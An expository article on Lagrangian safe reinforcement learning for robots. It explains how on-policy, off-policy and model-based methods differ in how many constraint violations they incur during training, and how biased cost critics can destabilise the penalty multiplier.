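# Off-policy and model-based Lagrangian reinforcement learning and the number of constraint violations on real robots

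## How violations add up while a robot learns

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, it reads its sensors, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The rule that turns sensor readings into actions is called the policy and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task. During training, the agent also tries bad actions. These do no harm in a simulator, but on a physical robot they wear out gearboxes, break nearby objects and may injure people.

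Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep such errors down. Its most common baseline is the Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Versions of the method need very different amounts of experience from the robot, and the argument for those that need less is that a robot that spends less time learning has less time to do damage. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) take this for granted in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, stating that methods with low sample efficiency need more interactions with the environment and therefore lead to more violations. This is right as long as the rate of violations does not rise as the number of steps falls, but the argument does not rule out such a rise.

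### The constrained Markov decision process

Most of this work shares one formal description, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. The constrained version adds a second signal, the cost, and a limit on it:

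$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, *r* and *c* are the reward and cost at step *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over the randomness in an episode of *T* steps. A human chooses the cost budget *d*. Often the cost is 1 if the robot is in a harmful state, such as contact with an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. A step with positive cost is a violation.

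A policy can satisfy this constraint and still behave in ways a layperson would not call safe. If the budget is 25, a policy can commit 25 violations in every episode, no matter how many episodes it runs. It can also commit none in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth, because the constraint applies to the average.

One could dispense with the constraint and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reasons against it. Nobody can tell before the run which penalty corresponds to the safety level they want. If it is too small the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing. The Lagrangian method therefore lets the penalty find its own level. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, follows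 the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big)$$

with η a step size and Ĵ<sub>c</sub> the current estimate of cost per episode. If the budget is 25 and the policy runs up 60, λ rises by 35η. If the policy runs up 20, λ falls by 5η.

The rule for updating λ reacts late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ adds up past errors, which makes it an integral controller, a type that tends to overshoot. Early in training λ is small, so the policy learns whatever earns reward, safe or not, and cost rises well above the budget *d*. λ keeps rising as long as cost stays above *d*, so it peaks just as cost returns to the budget. It then pushes cost well below *d*, after which λ shrinks and cost rises again. In one of their simulated training runs, with a four-legged robot and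 a budget of 200, cost and λ oscillated this way throughout, a quarter of a cycle apart. Proofs that Lagrangian methods converge have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues note that this implies many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. To correct this, they add terms for the current size of the error and for its trend.

Both the policy and the multiplier depend on estimates of an action's effects many steps later. A second network, called a critic, predicts the future reward from a given state or action, and a cost critic predicts the future cost.

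### What becomes of a recorded transition

Each step on the robot produces one transition, which is a record of the state, the action, the reward, the cost and the next state. Each transition takes a fraction of a second of real motion, and some transitions violate a constraint. Methods differ in how much they learn from each transition.

An on-policy method uses each transition for one round of updates and then deletes it. An off-policy method keeps it in a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and reuses it many times. *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms* (2022) reports that these buffers typically hold millions of samples. Old data stay useful because of Bellman's equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. This relation can be checked against any transition, whichever policy produced it, so a critic can train on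 experience from policies the agent no longer uses. According to OpenAI's teaching page *Algorithms*, a critic that fits Bellman's equation well does not guarantee a good policy, and methods of this kind can be brittle and unstable.

A model-based method uses each transition to train a world model, a learned simulator of the robot and its surroundings. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle of gathering transitions, fitting the model to them and using the model to plan or to improve the policy. Collisions inside the model hurt nobody, and it can generate as many as the policy needs to learn to avoid them. The main weakness is the model's accuracy, especially early on, when it has been trained on little data. Yu and colleagues warn that it may then predict that unsafe states are safe. In practice, model-based and off-policy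 methods overlap, since world-model methods also keep their real data in a replay buffer.

Off-policy and model-based methods can learn from one recorded collision many times. A method without a replay buffer loses what it learned from a collision when it discards the data. Ray and colleagues regard this as a basic limit on how few violations such methods can reach: "they must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them."

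### Why PPO-Lagrangian needs millions of steps

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard on-policy method. PPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier, λ, on cost. The current policy runs for a fixed number of steps to collect a batch of data. The algorithm makes several passes over the batch, shifting the policy slightly towards actions that turned out better than the critics had predicted, with cost weighted by λ. It then deletes the batch and collects another with the new policy.

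The deletion has a mathematical reason. The update estimates how reward and cost would change if the current policy changed slightly, and that estimate is an average over what the current policy does. After the first pass the policy has already moved, and the batch describes its predecessor. PPO corrects for this by weighting each transition with the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

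the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. While the two policies are close, the ratio stays near 1 and the correction is harmless. Suppose instead that the old policy chose some action 1% of the time and the new one chooses it 50% of the time. Each record of that action now counts fifty times, and a handful of lucky or unlucky samples decides the update. PPO therefore clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to move much further from the old policy. For the same reason, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the number of passes over each batch has to stay small. Whether PPO can get more out of older data is still a research topic, and *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) is a recent study of when and how it helps.

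Safety Gym, the set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues released in 2019, shows how many steps this takes. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while keeping out of hazard zones and away from fragile or moving objects. The three robots are Point, which slides about on a plane, Car, which has two driven wheels, and Doggo, a quadruped with twelve joint controls. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the experiments set the cost budget at 25. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, and Doggo for 100 million in batches of 60,000. For Point and Car, that makes only about 333 rounds of policy improvement, each using 30 new episodes. Smaller batches would allow more rounds, but each round would rely on a noisier estimate of reward and cost.

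Ray and colleagues chose to train for ten million steps. They did not measure the minimum needed, and for some tasks ten million was too few. Averaged over the 18 constrained tasks, PPO-Lagrangian finished with 24% of the reward that PPO earned without any constraint, and its violations per step over all of training were about a quarter of unconstrained PPO's. On the six Doggo tasks, the reward after 100 million steps rounded to 0.00. The settings were hand-tuned, so better tuning might have improved these results, and each experiment had only three repetitions.

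Simulators have since become so fast that few researchers have a reason to limit training steps. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs on graphics processors, gives every method 500 million steps. One such run of plain PPO took 13 minutes, while a robot that takes 50 control steps a second would need 116 days.

### Total violations as steps times rate

Ray and colleagues summarise the safety of a training run by its cost rate ρ: all the cost from the first step to the last, divided by the number of steps. As and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "cost regret". When cost is 0 or 1 at each step, the total number of violations *N* follows at once from the number of steps *T*:

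$$N = T \times \rho$$

In Safety Gym, a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. A run at exactly that rate meets its budget on average but still accumulates many unsafe steps.

| Training steps | Violations at a cost rate of 0.025 | Motion at 50 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1,500 | 20 minutes |
| 1 million | 25,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 10 million | 250,000 | 56 hours |
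| 100 million | 2,500,000 | 23 days |

The last column includes only time in motion, not resets, charging or repairs. A laboratory could perhaps tolerate 56 hours of motion. If each unsafe step is a contact with something hard, a quarter of a million of them would be more difficult to accept.

Real runs do not sit at the budgeted rate from the start. They begin with a policy that knows nothing of the hazards, and λ needs time to catch up. So the total has two sources: the violations that the budget permits, which accumulate for as long as training lasts, and the excess from periods when the policy was over budget. For *K* episodes with costs *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C*<sub>K</sub> the bookkeeping is exact:

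$$N = Kd \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\, C_k - d) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\, d - C_k)$$

The first term is the permitted amount, the second is the overshoot, and the third is the unused part of the budget. Shortening a run always shrinks the first term, but it shrinks the second only if the policy also takes fewer steps to learn to stay within its budget.

### Four measures of cost, and how they disagree

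Studies report safety in at least four ways.

- **Final evaluation cost** is the average cost per episode of the finished policy, in separate test episodes. As and colleagues use ten of these, with learning switched off. It contains nothing of what happened during training.
- **Cost rate** is the average cost per step over all of training.
- **Total violations** is the number of unsafe steps over all of training.
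- **Overshoot** is the part of the training cost that lies above the budget, episode by episode.

Two invented runs show how much these can differ. Both have episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25 violations per episode, and in both the policy averages 75 violations per episode until it learns to keep to the budget. In the long run, which lasts 10 million steps, this takes the first 1 million steps. In the short run, which lasts 1 million steps, it takes the first 300,000.

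| | Long run | Short run |
|---|---|---|
| Final evaluation cost | 25 | 25 |
| Cost rate | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Total violations | 300,000 | 40,000 |
| Overshoot | 50,000 | 15,000 |

The two runs have the same final cost. The long run has a lower cost rate, which makes it look safer even though it contains more than seven times as many violations, because nine million later steps with a low rate of violations dilute the high rate at the start. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate suits runs of similar length and that a much longer run can average away its early failures. For a physical robot, the total number of violations is the better guide. The short run has a tenth of the steps, so it would lose its advantage in total violations only if its cost rate reached 0.30, or 300 violations per episode.

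Overshoot reflects violations that the other training measures miss. Suppose four successive policies, each used for one episode, have expected costs of 0, 50, 0 and 50 against a budget of 25. Their average cost is 25, their total cost is 100 and their cost rate is 0.025, the same as for a policy that stays at 25 for four episodes. But two of the four policies have an expected cost of twice the budget. The final evaluation cost is 0 if training happens to stop after the third episode and 50 if it stops after the fourth.

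Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) study this effect, known in the theoretical literature as the cancellation of errors, in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Weak regret adds up *C*<sub>k</sub> − *d* over all episodes, so safe episodes offset unsafe ones and the total in the example is 0. Strong regret adds up only the positive differences and comes to 50. Earlier guarantees for Lagrangian methods in unknown environments covered only weak regret, and a method can satisfy them while repeatedly crossing the limit throughout training. Müller and colleagues prove a bound on strong regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so serious violations become rarer as learning proceeds. Their proof requires finite sets of states and actions and a policy already known to satisfy the constraints by a margin.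 A robot that learns from camera images with a neural network usually meets neither condition.

The gap between final cost and overshoot also appears in measurements. Tomilin and colleagues tracked the cost of four constrained methods at intervals during simulated training. On a task in which a humanoid has to run without breaking a speed limit, all four ended within the budget, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. PPO-Lagrangian with the corrected multiplier of Stooke and colleagues overshot less than the plain version on every task where either overshot. Tomilin and colleagues divide the overshoot by the length of training, which is fair for comparing their runs because they are equally long. With runs of different lengths, this measure would mislead in the same way as the cost rate. For example, the long run in the table would score 0.2 and the short one 0.6.

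Which violations to count is partly a matter of judgment. Ray and colleagues count them all, reasoning that equal total costs usually carry equal risk. That seems right for hardware, since a collision bends an arm just as badly when the budget allows for it. Overshoot measures only whether the method satisfied its constraint.

None of the four shows how bad a violation was. In Safety Gym the usual cost is 1 for any step in which something unsafe happens, whether the robot grazes a vase, drives into a pillar or enters a circle painted on the floor. Some tasks in CRAX use a graded cost that grows as the robot moves deeper into a hazard zone, which conveys a little about severity, but the sum is then no longer a number of violations. A count of unsafe steps can also include the same accident many times. A robot that leans against a wall for one second commits 50 violations at 50 steps a second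 and 500 at 500 steps a second. In Safety Gym, 100 violations may therefore come from one robot stuck against a pillar. In the formulation of Yu and colleagues, the episode ends at the first violation, so each violation is a separate failure.

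## Soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier

Soft actor-critic (SAC), published in 2018, is an off-policy algorithm in which a policy network, the actor, learns from critics that train on a replay buffer of past experience. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness, which stops the robot from settling too early on one way of acting. SAC-Lagrangian, an off-policy counterpart to PPO-Lagrangian, adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) give its losses in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* and say that it needs fewer samples than on-policy algorithms but "may be unsafe while learning".

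### One training cycle

At the start of each cycle, the actor turns the current state *s* into a probability distribution over actions, and the robot carries out an action *a* drawn from that distribution. The algorithm then stores the transition (*s*, *a*, *r*, *c*, *s*′), where *s*′ is the next state, in the replay buffer. The rest of the cycle is computation on a batch of stored transitions, typically a few hundred drawn at random, and causes no wear on the robot.

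The critics learn first. *Q*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*) predicts the future cost if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the current policy from then on. Later events count for less: an event *k* steps ahead has the weight γ<sup>k</sup>, where the discount γ is usually 0.99. The critic trains by temporal-difference learning, which uses Bellman's equation to set a target *y*<sub>c</sub> for each prediction:

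$$y_c = c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a'), \qquad J_C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q_c(s,a) - y_c\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a step has zero cost and the critic predicts a cost of 4 from the next state. The target is 0.99 × 4 = 3.96, so if the critic had predicted 2 for the current step, the update raises that prediction. Over many batches, these updates raise the predicted cost of the earlier actions that led to a collision. The current actor chooses the next action *a*′ even when the transition is very old, so the critic predicts the cost of the current policy.

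The reward critics work the same way, with the randomness bonus included:

$$y_r = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{r,i}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big)$$

Soft actor-critic uses two reward critics and takes the lower of their predictions to counteract the actor's tendency to favor actions that a critic overrates. For cost, taking the lower prediction would be optimistic. The standard version has a single cost critic, which can still underestimate the cost. The term −log π is large for improbable actions. Its average is the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness, and α sets its weight.

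The actor then changes so as to reduce

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\Big[\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_{r,i}(s,a) + \lambda\, Q_c(s,a)\Big]$$

where 𝒟 is the replay buffer. Since the critics are neural networks, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the action would alter predicted reward and predicted cost, and it shifts the actor accordingly. The SAC-Lagrangian code in OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, also divides this loss by 1 + λ, which keeps the updates from growing with the multiplier. Reward then has the weight 1/(1 + λ) and cost the weight λ/(1 + λ).

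Two losses remain, one for each of the adjustable weights:

$$J_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[-\alpha\,(\log \pi(a \mid s) + \bar{\mathcal{H}})\big], \qquad J_\lambda = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_\gamma - Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

The entropy weight α is a Lagrange multiplier too. It enforces a minimum randomness ℋ̄, and rises when the policy becomes too predictable. In the second loss, *d*<sub>γ</sub> is the cost budget in discounted units. The procedure that links the actor and the multipliers is dual gradient descent, which alternates a step on the policy with a step on the multipliers. The slope of *J*<sub>λ</sub> with respect to λ is the average of *d*<sub>γ</sub> − *Q*<sub>c</sub>, so a step downhill gives

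$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{Q}_c - d_\gamma)\big)$$

This is the rule from PPO-Lagrangian, with the critic's average prediction in place of the measured cost.

The documentation page SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* has an example with realistic settings: a budget of 25, an initial λ of 0.001, a step size η of 0.035 and an episode that costs 50. The plain rule gives

$$\lambda = 0.001 + 0.035 \times (50 - 25) = 0.876$$

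With the division by 1 + λ, the weight of cost in the actor's loss jumps from 0.1% to 47%. A second episode with a cost of 50 would raise λ to 1.751 and the weight to 64%. If the second episode's cost were only 20, λ would fall to 0.701.

### Converting the budget into discounted cost

That example uses the full cost of an episode, but the cost critic predicts discounted cost, so the budget has to be in the same units. If an episode has *T* steps and its cost spreads evenly over them, the conversion is

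$$d_\gamma = \frac{d}{T} \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma} = \frac{25}{1000} \cdot \frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{0.01} \approx 2.5$$

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, also divide a per-step limit by 1 − γ.

Leaving out the conversion disables the constraint. A policy with 50 violations per episode has a discounted cost of about 5, which is twice the converted budget of 2.5 but far below the unconverted budget of 25, so without the conversion λ falls to zero. The size of each λ update also depends on the units. With a predicted cost of 5 and a budget of 2.5, the same η of 0.035 raises λ by 0.0875, a tenth of the increase in the example.

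But cost is rarely spread evenly over an episode. Discounted from the first state, 25 violations in the first 25 steps have a cost of 22, while 25 in the last 25 steps have a cost of 0.001. The formal constraint in the paper by Yang and colleagues uses the discounted cost from the first state, but their loss for the multiplier averages the discounted cost over states from the replay buffer, which come from all parts of an episode. If the buffer covers the episode evenly, this average is about 2.5 again for the late violations but only 0.3 for the early ones, because few stored states precede them.

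OmniSafe avoids the problem by updating λ from the measured cost of whole episodes. This cost has no prediction error, but it comes from completed episodes, and the actor has been updated since then. The library also keeps λ at its initial value during a warm-up period, even if the robot has collisions.

### How many updates follow from one real step

The settings in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) show that repeated use of each transition, the usual explanation for SAC-Lagrangian's savings, cannot fully explain them. PPO-Lagrangian collects 20,000 steps and makes up to 40 passes over them. SAC-Lagrangian performs one update on 256 transitions for every 20 steps, so it uses each transition about 13 times on average.

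PPO-Lagrangian uses all 40 passes to make one small change to the policy, so it makes 500 changes in ten million steps. SAC-Lagrangian performs about 500,000 updates over the same number of steps, and each update can use any of the last million transitions.

The number of updates per real step can be chosen freely, limited mainly by computing speed and by how much a critic can learn from little data before it starts to fit its own errors. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) made two gradient steps per control step on a robot that took about 50 control steps a second. With batches of 256, each transition would be used about 500 times. Training on hardware took about 60,000 real steps, or 120,000 gradient steps, per walking policy, whereas an earlier SAC system needed 160,000 real steps on hardware for one policy. Ha and colleagues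 attribute the difference to updating at every step instead of between episodes, though they did not test this separately.

In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) trained every method for 3 million steps on a simulated task in which a Point robot has to reach goals. In evaluation after training, SAC-Lagrangian earned a reward of 20.6, compared with 7.1 for CPO and 9.9 for CUP, which are both on-policy methods. All three stayed within the cost budget of 25. Results were mixed on tasks in which a robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. With a one-legged hopper, CUP earned a higher reward than SAC-Lagrangian and had a lower cost.

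### Why the first violations come anyway

A violation changes the robot's behaviour only after it has entered the buffer, turned up in enough batches to alter the cost critic's predictions, raised λ and then altered the actor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violations, and at the start of training that penalty is close to zero.

One could start with a high λ. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a low initial value delays the agent's exploration of safe policies, which suggests that a higher one would help. But OmniSafe's guide *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large initial value or step size may leave the agent with little reward. Also, λ multiplies the output of the cost critic, and before the critic is trained, that output has nothing to do with walls or people. A high λ at this stage changes the robot's behavior, but there is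 no reason to expect it to make the robot safer.

Some early violations are therefore part of the method, unless knowledge of the hazards comes from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues get it by first training a "guide" policy in a controlled environment, such as a simulator, where its violations do no harm. The guide learns to move about safely without being trained on the later task. In one variant, the learner then acts on the real task until its first step that incurs a safety cost, after which the guide takes over for the rest of the episode.

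### Fixed and automatic multipliers

Spoor and colleagues tested how much performance depends on λ, mainly with PPO-Lagrangian and entirely in simulation. They trained a Point robot on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium (Circle, Goal, Button and Push) with a cost budget of 25, using ten million training steps and ten repetitions per setting. In the first experiment, they kept λ fixed throughout each run and tried about 25 values per task, starting at 0. They recorded reward and cost over the last 5% of training. Reward fell when λ was above the best value, at which cost just met the budget. This best value differed between tasks and followed no pattern that would help in choosing λ for a new task.

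They then adjusted λ automatically, starting at 0.001. These runs matched the best fixed λ on Circle and Goal and earned more reward on Button and Push. This is a good result for the method because nobody had to search for λ.

Training progressed differently, however. With λ fixed at its best value, reward grew gradually and the policy was fairly cautious throughout. With an automatic λ, the policy first gained reward by exceeding the budget and later came back within it. Spoor and colleagues think this can be an advantage, because bolder training may produce a better policy, which can then be selected and deployed. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on hardware the early violations mean collisions. The more cautious training is hard to achieve, though, because finding the best fixed λ took about 25 settings per task, and on a robot each of these trial runs would have violations of its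 own. A simulator might supply a usable value if its rewards and costs are close enough to the real ones.

In a comparison with six repetitions, the automatic runs exceeded the budget in 21% (Push) to 47% (Goal) of the training steps after they first met it. These figures exclude the initial overshoot. Adding a proportional term to the multiplier update, in the style of Stooke and colleagues, lowered the share on Circle and Push and raised it slightly on Button, but the runs with this update never met the budget on Goal.

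Spoor and colleagues report only preliminary results for SAC-Lagrangian, from the Circle task with 15 fixed values of λ and five repetitions. PPO-Lagrangian achieved a better trade-off between reward and cost. These results cover only one task, and the SAC actor's learning rate was very low, so other settings might well reverse the ranking.

### A limit on each step or on the whole episode

SAC-Lagrangian began with a constraint on reward rather than a budget per episode. Bohez and colleagues at DeepMind wanted smoother movements, because controllers that learn from reward alone tend to switch motors rapidly between extremes, which wears out a machine. They minimised a cost such as control effort while requiring a minimum level of task reward. They used MPO, an off-policy algorithm that scores a set of sampled actions and trains the policy to imitate the better ones.

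They also noticed that a walking robot can meet a minimum average speed by alternating between rushing and standing still. To prevent this, they placed a constraint on every state and replaced the single λ with a neural network λ(*s*) that outputs a multiplier for each state. They tested the approach in simulation and on a real robot arm.

A year later, Ha and colleagues added a safety constraint to SAC for a four-legged robot called Minitaur. It limits the tilt of the torso to 15 degrees of pitch and 30 degrees of roll:

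$$f_s = \min\big(15^\circ - |\text{pitch}|,\; 30^\circ - |\text{roll}|\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[f_s] \ge 0 \ \text{ at every step } t$$

Formally, this constrains each step. Training enforces the constraint more loosely, because it uses one λ for all steps and updates it with the average of *f*<sub>s</sub> over a batch, so moments when the robot stands level can offset moments when it is about to fall. With a learned λ, Yang and colleagues did not have to search for a penalty weight, although the best hand-tuned weight led to fewer falls in their simulated runs. They note that the method extends easily from a limit on each step to one on the cumulative cost, the commonly used form described above.

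A limit on expected cumulative cost and a limit on every state permit different behaviour. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that an expected cumulative cost spreads the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory. A car can keep a safe distance on average and still crash. But a limit on every state can't be met in some states. If a fast car is too close to an obstacle, no action can prevent the collision, and the multiplier for that state would grow without bound, so Yu, Ma and colleagues cap it.

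If the cost is never negative, the ordinary method can impose a limit on each step by setting the budget to zero. But the measured cost can then never be below the budget, so λ can rise but never fall. After enough violations, the penalty outweighs any reward, and the safest policy for many robots is to stand still.

### TD3-Lagrangian and CVPO

The multiplier works with any off-policy algorithm that has critics. TD3-Lagrangian builds on TD3, another algorithm from 2018, whose actor outputs a single action for each state. It explores by adding random noise to that action and has no entropy bonus, so its actor loss is shorter:

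$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[-Q_r(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda\, Q_c(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

TD3 also has two reward critics and uses the lower prediction for its targets, but its actor learns from only one critic. The cost critic and the rule for λ are the same as in SAC-Lagrangian.

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a larger change with a method called CVPO. Liu, Cen and colleagues object to training the actor and multiplier against each other because, for any fixed policy, the ideal λ is infinite if the policy is over budget and zero if it is under. λ therefore has no sensible value to settle at, and training depends heavily on how fast λ is updated. CVPO instead uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between computing a target distribution and fitting a model to it.

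In the expectation step, the algorithm takes a batch of states from the replay buffer, samples several actions for each from the current policy and has the critics score them. It then computes improved probabilities for these actions:

$$q(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - \lambda^* Q_c(s,a)}{\eta^*}\right)$$

Here η\* is a temperature that keeps *q* close to the current policy. Suppose the current policy gives two actions equal probability, one with a predicted reward of 10 and a cost of 4, the other with a reward of 8 and a cost of 1. With λ\* = 0 and η\* = 1, *q* makes the first about seven times as likely as the second. With λ\* = 1 and the same η\*, it makes the second nearly three times as likely as the first. The algorithm finds λ\* and η\* for each batch by solving a convex optimisation problem, which in most cases has exactly one solution. Because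 λ\* does not carry over from earlier batches, its past values cannot make it overshoot. In the maximisation step, the actor learns to reproduce *q* by supervised learning, again without moving too far from the old policy.

The solution exists only if some distribution close to the current policy satisfies the constraint according to the critics. When none does, λ\* goes to infinity. Liu, Cen and colleagues say that this rarely happens in practice if the expectation step allows large enough changes. Like SAC-Lagrangian, CVPO does not account for a hazard until its cost critic has learned to predict it.

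CVPO was tested on five simulated tasks with Point and Car robots, with ten repetitions, and violations were counted during training. For the same reward, CVPO had between a hundredth and a thousandth as many violations as the on-policy methods. The off-policy Lagrangian methods (SAC-Lagrangian, TD3-Lagrangian and a third related method) needed fewer steps than the on-policy methods. But in the last 20% of training they stayed within the constraint limit less reliably, even with the corrected multiplier of Stooke and colleagues.

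Liu, Zhang and Cong compare methods on eight simulated tasks with a budget of 25, five repetitions, and 1 or 3 million training steps depending on the task. The table gives the final evaluation cost per episode. Its last column shows their own method, SAC-SGPC, a version of SAC-Lagrangian.

| Simulated task | SAC-Lagrangian | TD3-Lagrangian | CVPO | SAC-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 22.1 | 20.0 | 10.7 | 7.0 |
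| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 195.3 | 9.9 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 17.1 | 72.9 | 10.8 | 4.0 |
| Walker, speed limit | 27.1 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 1.5 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.5 | 28.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Point robot, goals | 21.3 | 24.1 | 24.9 | 12.6 |
| Car robot, goals | 25.9 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 13.0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 26.9 | 16.5 | 25.1 | 14.4 |

SAC-Lagrangian ended over budget on four tasks, narrowly on three and at nearly eight times the budget on the fourth. The standard deviation on that fourth task was 389, so some episodes were far worse than others. CVPO exceeded the budget only once, by 0.1, but it earned about half the reward of SAC-Lagrangian on the humanoid task.

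Liu, Zhang and Cong blame the instability of the Lagrangian methods partly on the oscillation of λ that Stooke and colleagues described. They think the reward critics may also contribute, because they have learned mostly from unsafe behaviour and may be unreliable when the policy becomes safe. SAC-SGPC therefore adds a second multiplier that never falls. Whenever the cost critic predicts that the actor's action is over the limit, the algorithm tries small random changes to find a nearby action with a lower predicted cost, then trains the actor towards it. It does this only during updates, so the robot still executes the actor's original action, even if the cost critic predicts that it is unsafe.

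## Errors in the learned cost and how they are corrected

SAC-Lagrangian learns which actions are dangerous from its cost critic, which tends to underestimate cost. The actor then picks actions that are more dangerous than predicted, and the multiplier λ may fall when it should rise. Some remedies correct the critic's predictions, and others stabilize λ. The evidence for both comes from simulators, apart from one test on an online advertising platform.

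### Why the critic predicts too little cost

Suppose three actions each have a true future cost of 5, and the critic's prediction for each is either 4 or 6 with equal probability. Every prediction is right on average. But an actor that picks the action with the lowest prediction will find a 4 unless all three predictions happen to be 6, which has a probability of one in eight. The chosen action therefore has an average predicted cost of 4.25, while its true cost is still 5. With only two actions, the average would be 4.5. In general, if the errors ε average zero,

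$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\Big[\min_a \big(Q_c(s,a) + \varepsilon_a\big)\Big] \;\le\; \min_a Q_c(s,a)$$

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) traces the bias to this inequality. A real actor shifts a little towards lower predicted cost instead of comparing all possible actions, but *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that these small shifts have the same effect.

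The critic also learns from its own predictions (bootstrapping), so errors at later steps carry back to earlier ones. If every target is 0.02 too low and the discount is 0.99, the errors add up to about 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. A budget of 25 violations in 1,000 steps converts to a discounted cost of about 2.5, so the critic would predict about 0.5 for a policy that is exactly on budget.

Old data make the errors larger. The replay buffer holds actions that earlier policies chose, but the critic must predict the cost of the current policy's actions, and the buffer has no close example of some of them. If each of the three predictions were 2 or 8 instead of 4 or 6, the average prediction for the chosen action would drop from 4.25 to 2.75. The critic gets the missing example once the robot tries the action, which may cause a collision if the prediction was too low. Predictions that are too high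 can last much longer because the actor avoids those actions.

Wu and colleagues measured the bias by pausing SAC-Lagrangian's training at intervals, running 100 test episodes with the current policy and comparing their average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. On both simulated tasks they show, the prediction was far too low and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly. They plot the gap but do not quantify it. Gao and colleagues made the same comparison with 1,000 episodes for two on-policy methods, CPO and the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. Both methods discard old data, but the predictions were still consistently too low, so discarding old data is not enough to remove the bias.

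The critic can also underestimate cost at the very start of training if violations are rare, because the buffer then contains few of them and the critic predicts almost no cost anywhere. This can happen even while λ is close to zero, when the actor hardly tries to reduce cost and so has little reason to pick out low predictions. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found that critics underestimated cost early in training on simulated navigation tasks, and that policies went over budget in both training and test episodes. For tasks with sparse costs, they consider this underestimation a bigger obstacle than the way the robot explores.

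### How a small error reverses the multiplier

Errors in predicted reward are often harmless. If two actions have true values of 10 and 9 and the critic predicts 13 and 12, the actor still favors the better action. However, the multiplier λ rises or falls depending on whether the predicted cost is above or below a fixed budget. If the converted budget is 2.5, the true cost is 2.7 and the predicted cost is 2.4, λ falls even though the policy is over budget. The error is only 0.3, but each further update lowers the penalty again until the prediction rises above 2.5.

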